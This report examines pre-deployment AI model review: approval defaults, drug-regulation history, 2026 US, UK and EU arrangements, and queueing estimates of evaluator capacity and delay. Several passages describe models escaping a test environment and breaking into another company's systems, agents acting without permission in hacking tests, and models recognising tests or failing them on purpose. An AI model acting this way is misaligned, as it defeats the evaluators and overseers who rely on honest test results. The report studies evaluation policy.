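# Evaluation capacity and the costs of delay in pre-deployment AI review

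## What pre-deployment AI review is and who carries it out

In pre-deployment review, someone other than the developer tests an AI model before its release. The reviewer may be a government laboratory, an intelligence agency or a private firm. Reviewers usually look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping to make a biological weapon, and for ways around the developer's safeguards. Few people can do this work, and developers release new models every few months, so a finished model may have to wait for review. During that wait, the public gets neither the benefits nor the harms the model would have brought.

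On 26 June 2026, OpenAI postponed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request and released it only to a small group of vetted partners, whose details it shared with the authorities, according to Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6* (2026). Officials wanted early access to look for threats, from cyberattacks to military misuse, before the model came into wide use. OpenAI expected broader availability "in the coming weeks" and warned against making the arrangement permanent, because it would keep a useful tool from developers, businesses and security professionals. Whether the delay was worthwhile depended on what hostile users could do with the model and what everyone else would have done with it in the meantime, and nobody knew either that day.

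The rules of a review regime must specify what happens to a model before the reviewer has reached a decision. Under a default-deny rule, a developer may not release a model until a reviewer has cleared it. Under a default-allow rule, the developer may release the model unless a reviewer objects. The two rules give the same result when the reviewer reaches a firm conclusion on time. When the reviewer is late, short of staff or undecided, the developer may release the model only under default-allow.

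Either rule can produce the wrong result. A false clearance occurs when a model is released that a perfect review, meaning a hypothetical one with all the time and skill it needed, would have stopped or changed. A false hold occurs when a model is held back that such a review would have cleared. Both errors can occur without a reviewer examining the model and misjudging it. If a dangerous model is released under default-allow because nobody has tested it yet, that is a false clearance. A harmless model that waits in a queue for two months is a false hold for those two months, even if the reviewer clears it on the first day of work.

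### How the United States approves a drug

Drug regulators have faced the same choice for much longer, and the US procedure has produced a long record of each rule's effects. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that approves medicines, handles a new drug in a few steps.

A company with a promising compound, usually one it has already tested in animals, first files an investigational new drug application with the FDA for permission to test the compound in people. The company may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency orders a hold. Human trials have three phases. In phase 1, the company gives the drug to some 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to learn what doses they tolerate. In phase 2, it gives the drug to up to several hundred patients who have the disease and looks for early signs of benefit and common side effects. Phase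 3 trials compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, typically in 300 to 3,000 patients, and provide most of the evidence that it works. The company then submits all of this in a new drug application, which the agency must approve before the company may sell the drug. The agency's physicians, chemists and statisticians review the application, and the agency either approves the drug or sends the company a list of what is lacking.

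US drug law thus contains both defaults. A company may start trials if the FDA does not object within 30 days, but it may not sell the drug until the FDA approves it. Who does the testing also matters to anyone borrowing from this model. The drug company runs and pays for the trials, and FDA staff check the results. In AI review as governments now practise it, the reviewer generally runs its own tests, so its staff do work that the applicant does in medicine.

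Manufacturers have not always needed explicit approval to sell a new drug in the United States. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a manufacturer had to show the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. The application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected or extended the period.

Thalidomide ended that arrangement. The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It injured embryos, and by the usual estimate about 10,000 children were born with missing or shortened limbs and other damage. Many of them died early. The American licensee, Richardson-Merrell, applied to the FDA in September 1960. The application was assigned to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency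 only weeks before. Kelsey thought the safety data were poor. The drug would have gone on sale if she had not responded within 60 days, so each time the deadline approached she told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the clock. Doctors in Germany and Australia connected the drug with birth defects in late 1961, and Richardson-Merrell withdrew its application the following March. The FDA never approved thalidomide in those years, but the company had already sent more than two million tablets to American doctors as an "investigational" product, and a small number of American children suffered the same injuries.

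Senator Estes Kefauver's drug bill had stalled in Congress until the news about thalidomide revived it, and the Kefauver-Harris amendments became law in October 1962. They required manufacturers to provide "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies that a drug was effective, and to wait for the FDA's approval. They also tightened the FDA's control over human trials.

The effectiveness requirement added in 1962 would arguably not have stopped thalidomide by itself, because the drug was an effective sedative. Thalidomide failed on safety, and the 1938 act already required proof of safety. The 1962 change that directly addressed the episode was ending the automatic approval of drugs when the FDA missed a deadline. Kelsey kept thalidomide out by acting before each deadline, and a busier reviewer who missed one would have let it in. Since 1962, a shortage of reviewers at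 the FDA has delayed drugs instead of letting them onto the market.

### The United States: two channels, both voluntary on paper

No US body has powers over AI models like those the FDA has over drugs. The oldest federal tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025 and continued the testing. The agreements are voluntary. CAISI can test a model and tell the developer what it found, but it cannot stop a release.

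The centre has since been renamed again, and its position has become somewhat less secure. By early November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The new name presumably follows from an executive order directing the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", which Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* described in October. The older abbreviation, CAISI, is still commonly used.

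The centre's leadership has changed as often. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired that person within days. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported in July that the next director, Chris Fall, had resigned after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, had become acting head. The post still had no permanent holder in November. The centre formally belongs to the Commerce Department, but two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems perform, and members of Congress began asking why in August. Some critics fear that the White House will soften findings to suit the industry. Others expect the closer relationship to bring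 the centre more standing and perhaps more money. Its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

The newer channel runs through the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals intelligence service. Its basis is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, meaning their ability to hack, and to set a threshold on that measure. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered, give the government access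 to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners. Nothing in the section may be read as authorising a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit.

The order's 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, and the order does not limit the time between that release and the public one. A developer that used the full 30 days and then spent six weeks with its partners would reach the public after about ten weeks. The order attaches no consequence to day 30, whether or not the government has finished by then, and it gives developers no right they could enforce in court. Its threshold covers only hacking, so a model with dangerous biology capabilities but modest hacking skill would fall below it. The section does not name CAISI. The Commerce Department takes part through NIST's director, whom the lead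 agencies must consult.

The framework exists, but the public has not seen it. A White House official said it was complete by the August deadline but would not say what it contained, who had read it or when companies would start to use it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The government shares the threshold with developers only "as appropriate". CBS News found the framework still unpublished on 10 September. That month, the administration reached an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project after a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, but then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

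Keeping a hacking benchmark secret has an obvious justification, since publishing it would show adversaries what to look for and developers what to train for. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises the narrower objection that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, while no outsider with the right expertise can catch a mistake. The government has also not published any criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Outsiders who do not know the threshold cannot count the models above it, so they cannot tell how much reviewing the government has taken on.

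It is unclear how voluntary the review is in practice. In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026) that the administration had begun to decide which companies and other organizations could use the newest models, a decision developers had previously made themselves. A White House official replied that it does not provide approvals for private companies' releases. Yet by September a senior US official was describing American testing ahead of any sharing with foreign testers as "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) goes further and treats approval before release as effectively the administration's current approach. The text of the order is default-allow, but a company preparing to go public, as both OpenAI and Anthropic were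 in June, may find a White House request hard to tell from a command. The GPT-5.6 launch suggests that the largest developers behave as if the rule were closer to default-deny.

Other federal measures address the companies more than particular models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that six AI firms signed a voluntary accord with the White House at the end of September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The administration has not said how it will check compliance. The Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Trump set up this four-member group to coordinate federal policy, and it answers to him and his chief of staff. An audit of a company's risk management overlaps with model testing but does not replace it.

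Congress may replace these arrangements. Hashim and colleagues count three serious bills in early December, none of which is law. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is default-deny, meaning a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act prescribes the least and sets no binding federal safety standards. Like MONITOR, it relies on independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that the government would license to check developers' safety claims.

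Two states have already passed laws on frontier AI, but neither requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, publish a report on each new model at release, and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours.

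### The United Kingdom and the European Union

Britain's reviewer is the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. Like CAISI, it depends on agreements with developers and cannot block a release. It has typically tested major models before they reach the public. Its access to American models depends on the consent of the companies and, as became clear in autumn 2026, on the wishes of the American government.

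On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them, according to reports summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on computer security. Anthropic had already declined to submit another model to AISI earlier that month. The administration then changed its mind. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) relays an 11 October *Telegraph* report that American developers may again give AISI early access without the administration objecting. The lack of a British review delayed no launches during the dispute, because under default-allow a model is released even if a reviewer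 has been unable to test it first.

The European Union has written more binding law than either country, but it has no approval step for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of these models must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, must also notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its large-scale risks, and report serious incidents. Most of the large Western developers have signed a code of practice under which they also send the Commission's AI Office a safety report on each such model around the time of release. The AI Office may read the report and ask questions, and the Commission can fine a provider or, in a serious enough case, require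 it to withdraw a model. But the developer does not have to wait for an answer before releasing the model, so the EU system is default-allow in the terms used above.

### Two ways in which a model is unlike a drug

The record of drug approval carries over to AI only in part, and two differences decide much of what does not.

A developer can change an AI model every week, whereas a drug manufacturer must go back to the FDA to make any significant change to an approved formula. The developer can train the model further, rewrite the standing instructions that steer its answers, loosen the filter that screens users' requests, or connect the model to new tools, and any of these may alter what the model is able or willing to do. If a model changes weekly, a 30-day review ends with a verdict on a version about four updates old. A clearance therefore covers a single version, and someone has to decide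 which changes require a new review. Reviewing every change would mean about fifty reviews a year for one model, while reviewing none would soon leave the clearance covering a version that nobody uses. The ability to change a model quickly also makes problems easier to fix. A drug's molecule can't be altered in the middle of a trial, but when testers find a hole in a model's safeguards, the developer can often close it within days and submit the repaired version.

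Models also differ from drugs, and from one another, in how fully they can be recalled after release. A model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. With a hosted model, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls, and users send requests over the internet. The developer can switch the model off for all users or only some of them. In June 2026, for example, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its frontier models. With published weights, anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and train the safeguards out of it, and nobody can recall those copies. Drugs fall between these two cases because a recall leaves some pills in people's homes, but those pills eventually run out, unlike copies of a file.

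If reviewers wrongly clear a hosted model, the developer can shut it off once someone notices the problem, though that doesn't undo what users have already done with it. Published weights can't be recalled, so a reviewer may reasonably clear a hosted model but hold one whose weights will be published, even if both have the same test result. A hosted model's weights can also be stolen, and the developer can't shut off the thief's copy.

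## Measuring review capacity and predicting the wait

Review capacity is the number of reviews of a stated depth that the available evaluators can finish in a year. The definition includes depth because a team can always finish more reviews by doing less in each. A regime that promises more reviews than its evaluators can do will either keep developers waiting or skimp on the tests.

Legislators have had to set budgets without such a figure. In 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte proposed raising CAISI's funding to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because, as FedScoop reported, it was not yet possible to know exactly what the centre would need.

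### What a review uses up

Most of the cost of an evaluation is skilled people's time. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that CAISI would spend only 8% as much on computing as on staff and overhead. Starting a benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks, is a small part of an evaluator's work. A model's performance depends heavily on its scaffolding, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions, so evaluators try many set-ups to find the one in which the model does best. Then they read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to check whether it solved a task by brute force or failed because the question was faulty.

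Some evaluators need security clearances. CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across government may take part, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a taskforce that CAISI draws on, with experts from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. Specialists on loan add capacity only for the weeks their home agencies can spare them, so a list of members overstates the taskforce's capacity.

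Computing may matter more than its share of the budget suggests. In July 2026 AISI warned that developers and governments risk underestimating a model's hacking ability if they test it cheaply, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An AI agent trying to break into a network can keep trying for as long as someone pays for the computing. If the evaluator stops the agent after an hour and records a failure, an attacker who paid for a longer run might still succeed. AISI has also released optstop, free software that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough, which leaves more computing for the tests that need it.

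A reviewer also needs a suitable version of the model. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so that evaluators can see what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. Someone at the developer has to prepare that version, arrange secure access and answer questions. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that this work can strain a developer's staff, and the people with the right experience may have no time for it. The bottleneck can therefore be outside the review office. In September 2026, for example, AISI had plenty of evaluators, but American companies withheld their new models from it.

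Finally, the reviewer needs valid tests and a safe place to run them. IFP expects most of CAISI's early technical work to go into building tests, which it thinks can then be used for many years without major updates. That seems optimistic for hacking tests, because once a model solves every task, the evaluator cannot tell how much more it could do. Running tests safely also takes work. AISI has published an incident report on agents that acted without permission during a hacking test, and on 1 October 2026 it described security changes to its evaluations and the work that remained.

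A planner can turn such an inventory into a capacity by dividing the yearly supply of each resource by the amount one review uses. The smallest result is the number of reviews possible in a year, and adding more of the other resources does not raise it.

As a worked example, an invented review office has one evaluation team, which spends four weeks on an average review and works all 52 weeks of the year because colleagues cover for absences. The team can finish 13 reviews a year. The office has enough cleared staff for 28 reviews, enough computing for 30 and enough access agreements for 40, so the team limits its capacity to 13, and a bigger computing budget would not raise it. A second team would double capacity to 26. A third would add only two more reviews, because the office would then run out of cleared staff.

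### What real reviewers have finished, and how long they had

NIST announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, including some of advanced models that developers had not released. The centre signed its first agreements with developers in August 2024, so if it did all the work after that date, it finished about two evaluations a month. This rate measures output but is not enough to establish capacity, because the count combines tests done before and after release, and NIST did not say whether the evaluations were quick checks or month-long investigations.

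According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), AISI evaluated over 30 models in the two years from November 2023, or about 15 a year. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff. Dividing staff by models per year gives nearly seven staff-years per model, but this is far more than a review takes, since many of the staff do research and the institute grew during the period. A planner would need timesheets to measure the actual staff time per review.

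CAISI is much smaller. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so the $15 million it counts as the centre's budget would pay for at most 43 of them, with nothing left for computing. ABC News reported in November that the centre had also lost staff. In its budget for a centre that could do everything the administration has asked, IFP allots $24.6 million a year to developing tests and standards and $13.7 million to monitoring the field and running the tests. If all of that went on technical staff, it would pay for about 70 people on the first task and 39 on the second. Hiring them would be slow. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* attributes the delays to burdensome federal hiring rules and capped pay, and adds that agencies are short of computers cleared for classified work.

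Private evaluators are also few. In March 2026, the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) carried out the first "embedded" assessment of a frontier developer, working inside the company with access like an employee's. One person spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that the investigators could not query the model involved and had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

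The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations. That is four weeks, the same as an average review at the invented office. Executive Order 14409 sets a US maximum of 30 calendar days, which contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so it allows little more than the EU minimum.

Developers have often allowed much less time. Claude Sonnet 4's outside evaluators had one week, according to Charnock and colleagues' paper on access. AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had at most a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic released both models in 2025, and access has since improved in some cases. But a regime that adopted the four-week standard would need roughly four times the evaluator time per model that those reviews received, and covering more models would add to the total.

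### How long a model waits at the invented office

Suppose developers submit 12 models a year to the hypothetical office, which can review 13. The team would be idle for about four weeks a year, yet under ordinary assumptions about timing, the average model would take a year to go from submission to verdict.

The team cannot save idle time for busier months, so if nobody submits a model in March, it loses that month's capacity. If three developers submit in April, two models have to wait, and the team can fit in only one extra review a year to clear the backlog. Telephone engineers faced the same problem a century ago when they had to decide how many lines an exchange needed, and queueing theory grew out of their work.

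Two assumptions keep the calculation simple. Developers submit models at random, so a submission is equally likely in any week, whatever happened the week before. Review lengths follow an exponential distribution with an average of four weeks, so many reviews are short and a few are very long. Let *a* be the number of models submitted in a year and *W* the average time, in weeks, from submission to verdict.

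An office that receives *a* models a year and keeps each for *W* weeks has on average *a* × *W* / 52 models waiting or under review. This is Little's law, and it holds for any stable queue. For example, a hotel that checks in ten guests a day for three nights each has thirty guests on an average night.

Because submissions come at random, a new model finds that average number of models ahead of it. The team will need four weeks, on average, for each of them. This is true even of the review already under way, since with lengths that vary in this manner, the time already spent on a review gives no clue to the time it still needs. After that, the new model needs four weeks of its own. The total is therefore

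*W* = 4 + 4 × (*a* × *W* / 52)

Since 4/52 is 1/13, the equation rearranges to

*W* = 52 / (13 − *a*)

The divisor is the office's spare capacity, in reviews per year, so halving it doubles the total time, *W*. Subtracting the four weeks of review from *W* gives the wait before the review begins. Utilisation, the share of capacity in use, is *a* divided by 13.

| Models submitted a year | Utilisation, one team | Total time, one team | Wait before review, one team | Wait before review, two teams |
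|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 46% | 7.4 weeks | 3.4 weeks | 0.2 weeks |
| 8 | 62% | 10.4 weeks | 6.4 weeks | 0.4 weeks |
| 10 | 77% | 17.3 weeks | 13.3 weeks | 0.7 weeks |
| 11 | 85% | 26 weeks | 22 weeks | 0.9 weeks |
| 12 | 92% | 52 weeks | 48 weeks | 1.1 weeks |

With one team, the total time triples when the number of models rises from 10 a year to 12. At 13 a year, the queue grows without limit, so the formula gives no answer.

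Planners can easily undercount *a* by leaving out repaired versions that need another review. If two of ten models each come back once for a full review, the office faces 12 reviews a year, and the wait for each rises from about 13 weeks to 48. Updates after release add more reviews. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want an audit's findings to expire automatically once their assumptions no longer hold. Each expiry that leads to a new review also adds to *a*.

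The last column of the table shows what happens if the invented office hires a second team and both take models from one queue. At 12 models a year the wait falls from 48 weeks to about one, although the office has only doubled its staff.

A model now waits only if it arrives when both teams are busy. How often that happens depends on how much of the time the office has two or more models. Over a long period, the office goes from no models to one as often as it goes from one to none. Developers submit 12 models a year and a single busy team finishes 13, so the office has one model for 12/13 as much time as it has none. With two or more models, both teams work and together finish 26 a year, so the office has two models for 12/26 as much time as it has one, three for 12/26 as much time as it has two, and so on. These shares must add up to the whole year, so the office has no models for 37%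 of the time, one for 34%, and two or more for 29%. Therefore 29% of models have to wait. Those models wait 52 / (26 − 12), or 3.7 weeks, on average. The average across all models, including those that start at once, is 1.1 weeks.

This result depends partly on the teams sharing a queue. If each team had its own queue and received six models a year, the average wait would rise to 3.4 weeks, because one team would sometimes sit idle while models waited for the other. An office that splits its staff into specialist teams, say one for biology and one for hacking, loses some of this benefit.

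### When review lengths or launch dates are more regular

If every review took exactly four weeks, the 48-week wait would halve to 24. At 92% utilisation, the average wait is 12 times the average time left on the review in progress when a new model arrives. With fixed lengths, a model arrives on average halfway through a review, with two weeks left, so the wait is 12 × 2 = 24 weeks. With lengths that vary at random, the time left averages four weeks, because a new model is more likely to arrive during a long review than a short one. A standard timetable could therefore shorten the wait considerably even if the average review took just as long.

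Launches that come in bunches, like the three releases of 22 September 2026, have the opposite effect. If models reached the invented office only in groups of three, still at about ten models a year, the average total time would double from 17.3 weeks to 34.7. In groups of two, it would be 26 weeks. Competing developers have reason to launch close together, so the assumption of random arrivals is probably too optimistic.

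If developers submitted 12 models a year at even intervals and every review took exactly four weeks, no model would have to wait, even at 92% utilisation. An office that could book submissions in advance would come closer to this regular schedule. But developers often can't say months ahead when a model will be ready, and they have commercial reasons not to share their plans.

The formula also gives a long-run average, which an office near full utilisation takes a very long time to reach. If the invented office opened with an empty queue and received 12 models a year, the average wait would take decades to settle at 48 weeks, and the first models would wait much less. In practice, the first sign of high utilisation is that the office struggles to clear a backlog. It can review only one more model a year than it receives, so a backlog of three models takes about three years to clear. Losing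 a month to a security incident would use up the whole year's spare capacity.

### How a shortage hides in shallow reviews

Developers would not wait a year for a verdict on a model they may have replaced by then. A real office with 12 submissions and the capacity to review 13 would come under pressure long before the queue reached its long-run length, and the simplest way to relieve that pressure would be to do less in each review.

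Shortening reviews is tempting because, by the formula, even a modest cut greatly reduces delay. If the invented office cut its average review from four weeks to three, its capacity would rise to 17.3 a year, and with 12 submissions the total time would fall from 52 weeks to under 10. Cutting the review to two weeks would bring the total below four weeks, about as good a result as adding a second team, at no extra expense. Statistics on waiting times would show the improvement but not the problems that evaluators missed because they had less time.

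A fixed launch date has the same effect, even if no one at the office decides to cut corners. Suppose developers would not wait, so the invented office had to start each review at once or miss the model. With 12 launches a year and one team, it would miss 48% of them, but it would have no queue and no late reviews.

A review may be short because the developer has a release date to meet, so a short review doesn't prove that evaluators were scarce. The consequences for the review are the same either way. Charnock and colleagues argue in their paper on access that evaluators with three weeks or less can use basic prompts, public benchmarks and their existing tools, and often find only obvious weaknesses. Such evaluators usually lack the time to design a new test, adapt an old one to the model, build scaffolding for it or repeat a test that failed for technical reasons. If nobody repeats the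 failed test, the result is easy to mistake for evidence that the model lacks the ability.

Repetition takes so long because evaluators need many attempts to catch rare behavior. If a model does something dangerous once in every thousand attempts, an evaluator who runs 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of seeing it and needs about 3,000 for a 95% chance. Millions of users will together make a thousand attempts within hours of release.

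Deeper access to the model can save some of this labour. Evaluators usually have black-box access, meaning they can send the model requests and read its answers. If the developer also reveals the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word, evaluators can estimate how likely some rare behaviours are without waiting for them to turn up. If they are allowed to train the model further, they can look for abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out. Evaluators can learn more in a week with such access than in a month without it, so a review's depth depends on access as well as time. But both kinds of access expose trade secrets and could help a thief or a dishonest evaluator.

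A shortage of review capacity can lead to thin testing, which is more dangerous than long waits but doesn't show up in an office's published waiting times. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities that would reveal much of this thin testing. They observe that evaluators often work under intense time pressure, which makes mistakes more likely. They want each report to state the exact version tested, the number of runs, the uncertainty in the results and the time allowed for interpreting them before release. The last item is unusual, and it is useful because a team that finishes testing the day before launch has no time to follow up on odd results.

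Brundage and colleagues offer a coarser scale, with four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of a whole company. The lowest matches the best current practice. The next requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's word, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider the top two not yet feasible. An office could assign a similar level to every review it counts. If the number of reviews rose while the average level fell, outsiders would know that the extra capacity had come from making reviews less thorough.

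### When the model recognises the test

Evaluators learn less from a week of testing if the model can recognise that it is being tested. The problem is greatest in alignment evaluations, which examine what a model chooses to do, such as whether it deceives its users, rather than what it can do. A model that behaves well in such a test may be reliable, or it may behave well because it has recognised the test. Apollo Research raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates.

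Testing a model that often suspects it is being tested can take many more runs. If a model remarked in 95% of runs that it might be in a test, an evaluator would need about 2,000 runs to collect 100 without such a remark. Those 100 might still mislead, because a model can suspect a test without writing so, and the scenarios that raise no suspicion may be the ones that offer the least temptation. Counting the remarks also wouldn't show how often suspicion changed the model's behavior, since a model may note that it could be in a test and then act as it would have anyway. An evaluator who can't tell whether suspicion changed the behavior has to report a weaker conclusion from the same amount of work.

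Tests of ability are less affected when a model recognises that it is being tested, because it can't pass a hard hacking exercise merely by knowing that it is an exercise. But it could fail one on purpose, so evaluators have to look for signs of deliberate failure. Full transcripts of the developer's own tests would help them judge whether a model behaved well only because it recognised the test, as Charnock and colleagues point out, but reading those transcripts takes time.

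Evaluators can also build scenarios that look more like real use, or run the same scenario with and without the clues that reveal that it is a test, but these remedies take time too. If this work added one week to each review at the invented office, the office's capacity would fall from 13 reviews a year to 10.4. With ten models submitted a year, the average total time would rise from 17 weeks to 130.

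## Estimating what a delay costs

With ten submissions a year, the hypothetical office takes an average of 17.3 weeks to reach a verdict on a model. To judge whether that is too long, a planner needs to know what the public loses in each week of waiting. There is no established figure for AI. Economists and pharmacologists have argued about the same question for medicines since the early 1970s, and several of their disputes bear directly on how to estimate the loss for AI.

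### How Britain got new drugs first

A drug lag is the delay between a medicine reaching patients in one country and reaching them in another. William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, measured the American lag against Britain, assuming that the two countries' drug regulation had been far more similar before the 1962 amendments than after them. In *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973), he compared the drugs that each country introduced from 1962 to 1971. Nearly four times as many drugs became available only in Britain as became available only in the United States. When both countries introduced a drug but at different dates, Britain was first about twice as often as the United States. The gap was widest for a few groups of drugs, including those for the heart, the lungs and bacterial infections.

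A country with fewer new drugs may have avoided some bad ones, so Wardell also asked whether the missing drugs were any good. *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (Seidman, 1977) reports that he reviewed the medical evidence on most of them and generally concluded that American patients should have had them. He also surveyed doctors. British doctors thought the drugs were important. American doctors were mostly unaware of them, but those who knew of a drug usually wanted it approved. Britain had suffered more side effects from new drugs, but Wardell judged that harm small compared with the benefit. The survey is probably the weakest part of his case, since doctors tend to think well of what they already prescribe.

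Judgments about particular drugs could also change with time. At a Senate hearing in 1973, a critic of the 1962 law cited practolol, a heart drug, as an example of what Americans were missing. Some patients with asthma or heart failure could tolerate it but not propranolol, the similar drug sold in the United States. But *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (Gieringer 1985) includes practolol in a list of drug disasters, with about 1,000 claims of injury in Britain between 1969 and 1975.

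At least part of the lag had little to do with the law. Several FDA staff members told Seidman that one official had been able to block heart drugs, and that he distrusted anything a drug company told him and believed there were enough drugs already. The agency approved no new cardiovascular drug between 1968 and 1972. Its managers began removing such bottlenecks in 1970, and in 1974 Wardell told the Senate that the FDA had "improved markedly".

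### Peltzman's estimate of the loss

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to estimate the overall cost of the 1962 amendments. He began by counting "new chemical entities", drugs whose active ingredient nobody had marketed before. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 of them a year from 1951 to 1962 and only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

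Peltzman estimated how many new drugs there would have been without the amendments by fitting an equation to data from 1948 to 1962. It predicted the number of new drugs from the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already developed. When he extended it beyond 1962, it predicted about 41 new drugs a year. That was about 25 a year more than the actual number, and he attributed the whole difference to the amendments.

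He then estimated the consumer surplus from those drugs, which is the most that buyers would have paid minus what they did pay. A patient who would have paid $5 for a prescription that costs $3 gains $2. From prices and market shares, Peltzman calculated that one year's new drugs had given buyers $51.9 million of surplus annually before the amendments and gave them $9.9 million afterwards. Because a drug goes on helping people for years, he treated the $42 million difference as a permanent yearly loss. At an interest rate of 10%, that is equivalent to losing $42 million / 0.10, or $420 million, at once. The country lost another $420 million with each further year's missing drugs.

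The amendments were supposed to offset this loss by stopping people from wasting money on drugs that did not work. Peltzman reasoned that if exaggerated claims had fooled doctors before 1962, doctors would have learned from experience and sales would have dropped. But the drugs introduced in 1960–62 had an average of 8.3% of their markets after one year and the same share after four. Hospitals, whose buyers were presumably better informed, were more cautious at first. After one year, new drugs accounted for 5.6% of their spending in the relevant categories, compared with 14% elsewhere. After four years, the hospitals' figure had doubled to 11.8%, so they seemed to have come to agree with ordinary doctors about the drugs.

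As a check, Peltzman used the American Medical Association's published evaluations to make a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the waste avoided, which came to $100–150 million a year. He thought this was more than double the true figure, because sales of poor drugs fell quickly. In his final tally, patients lost $300–400 million a year in surplus and about $50 million more through weaker price competition. After allowing for the waste avoided, he compared the net effect to a 5–10% tax on the $5 billion that Americans spent on prescription drugs each year.

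### Objections to Peltzman

By Peltzman's own count, the number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before Congress passed the amendments. He replied that his equation accounted for nearly all of that drop and predicted a recovery, which never came. But he had fitted the equation to those same years, with only 15 observations, so the match is weak evidence of how well it would predict the following decade.

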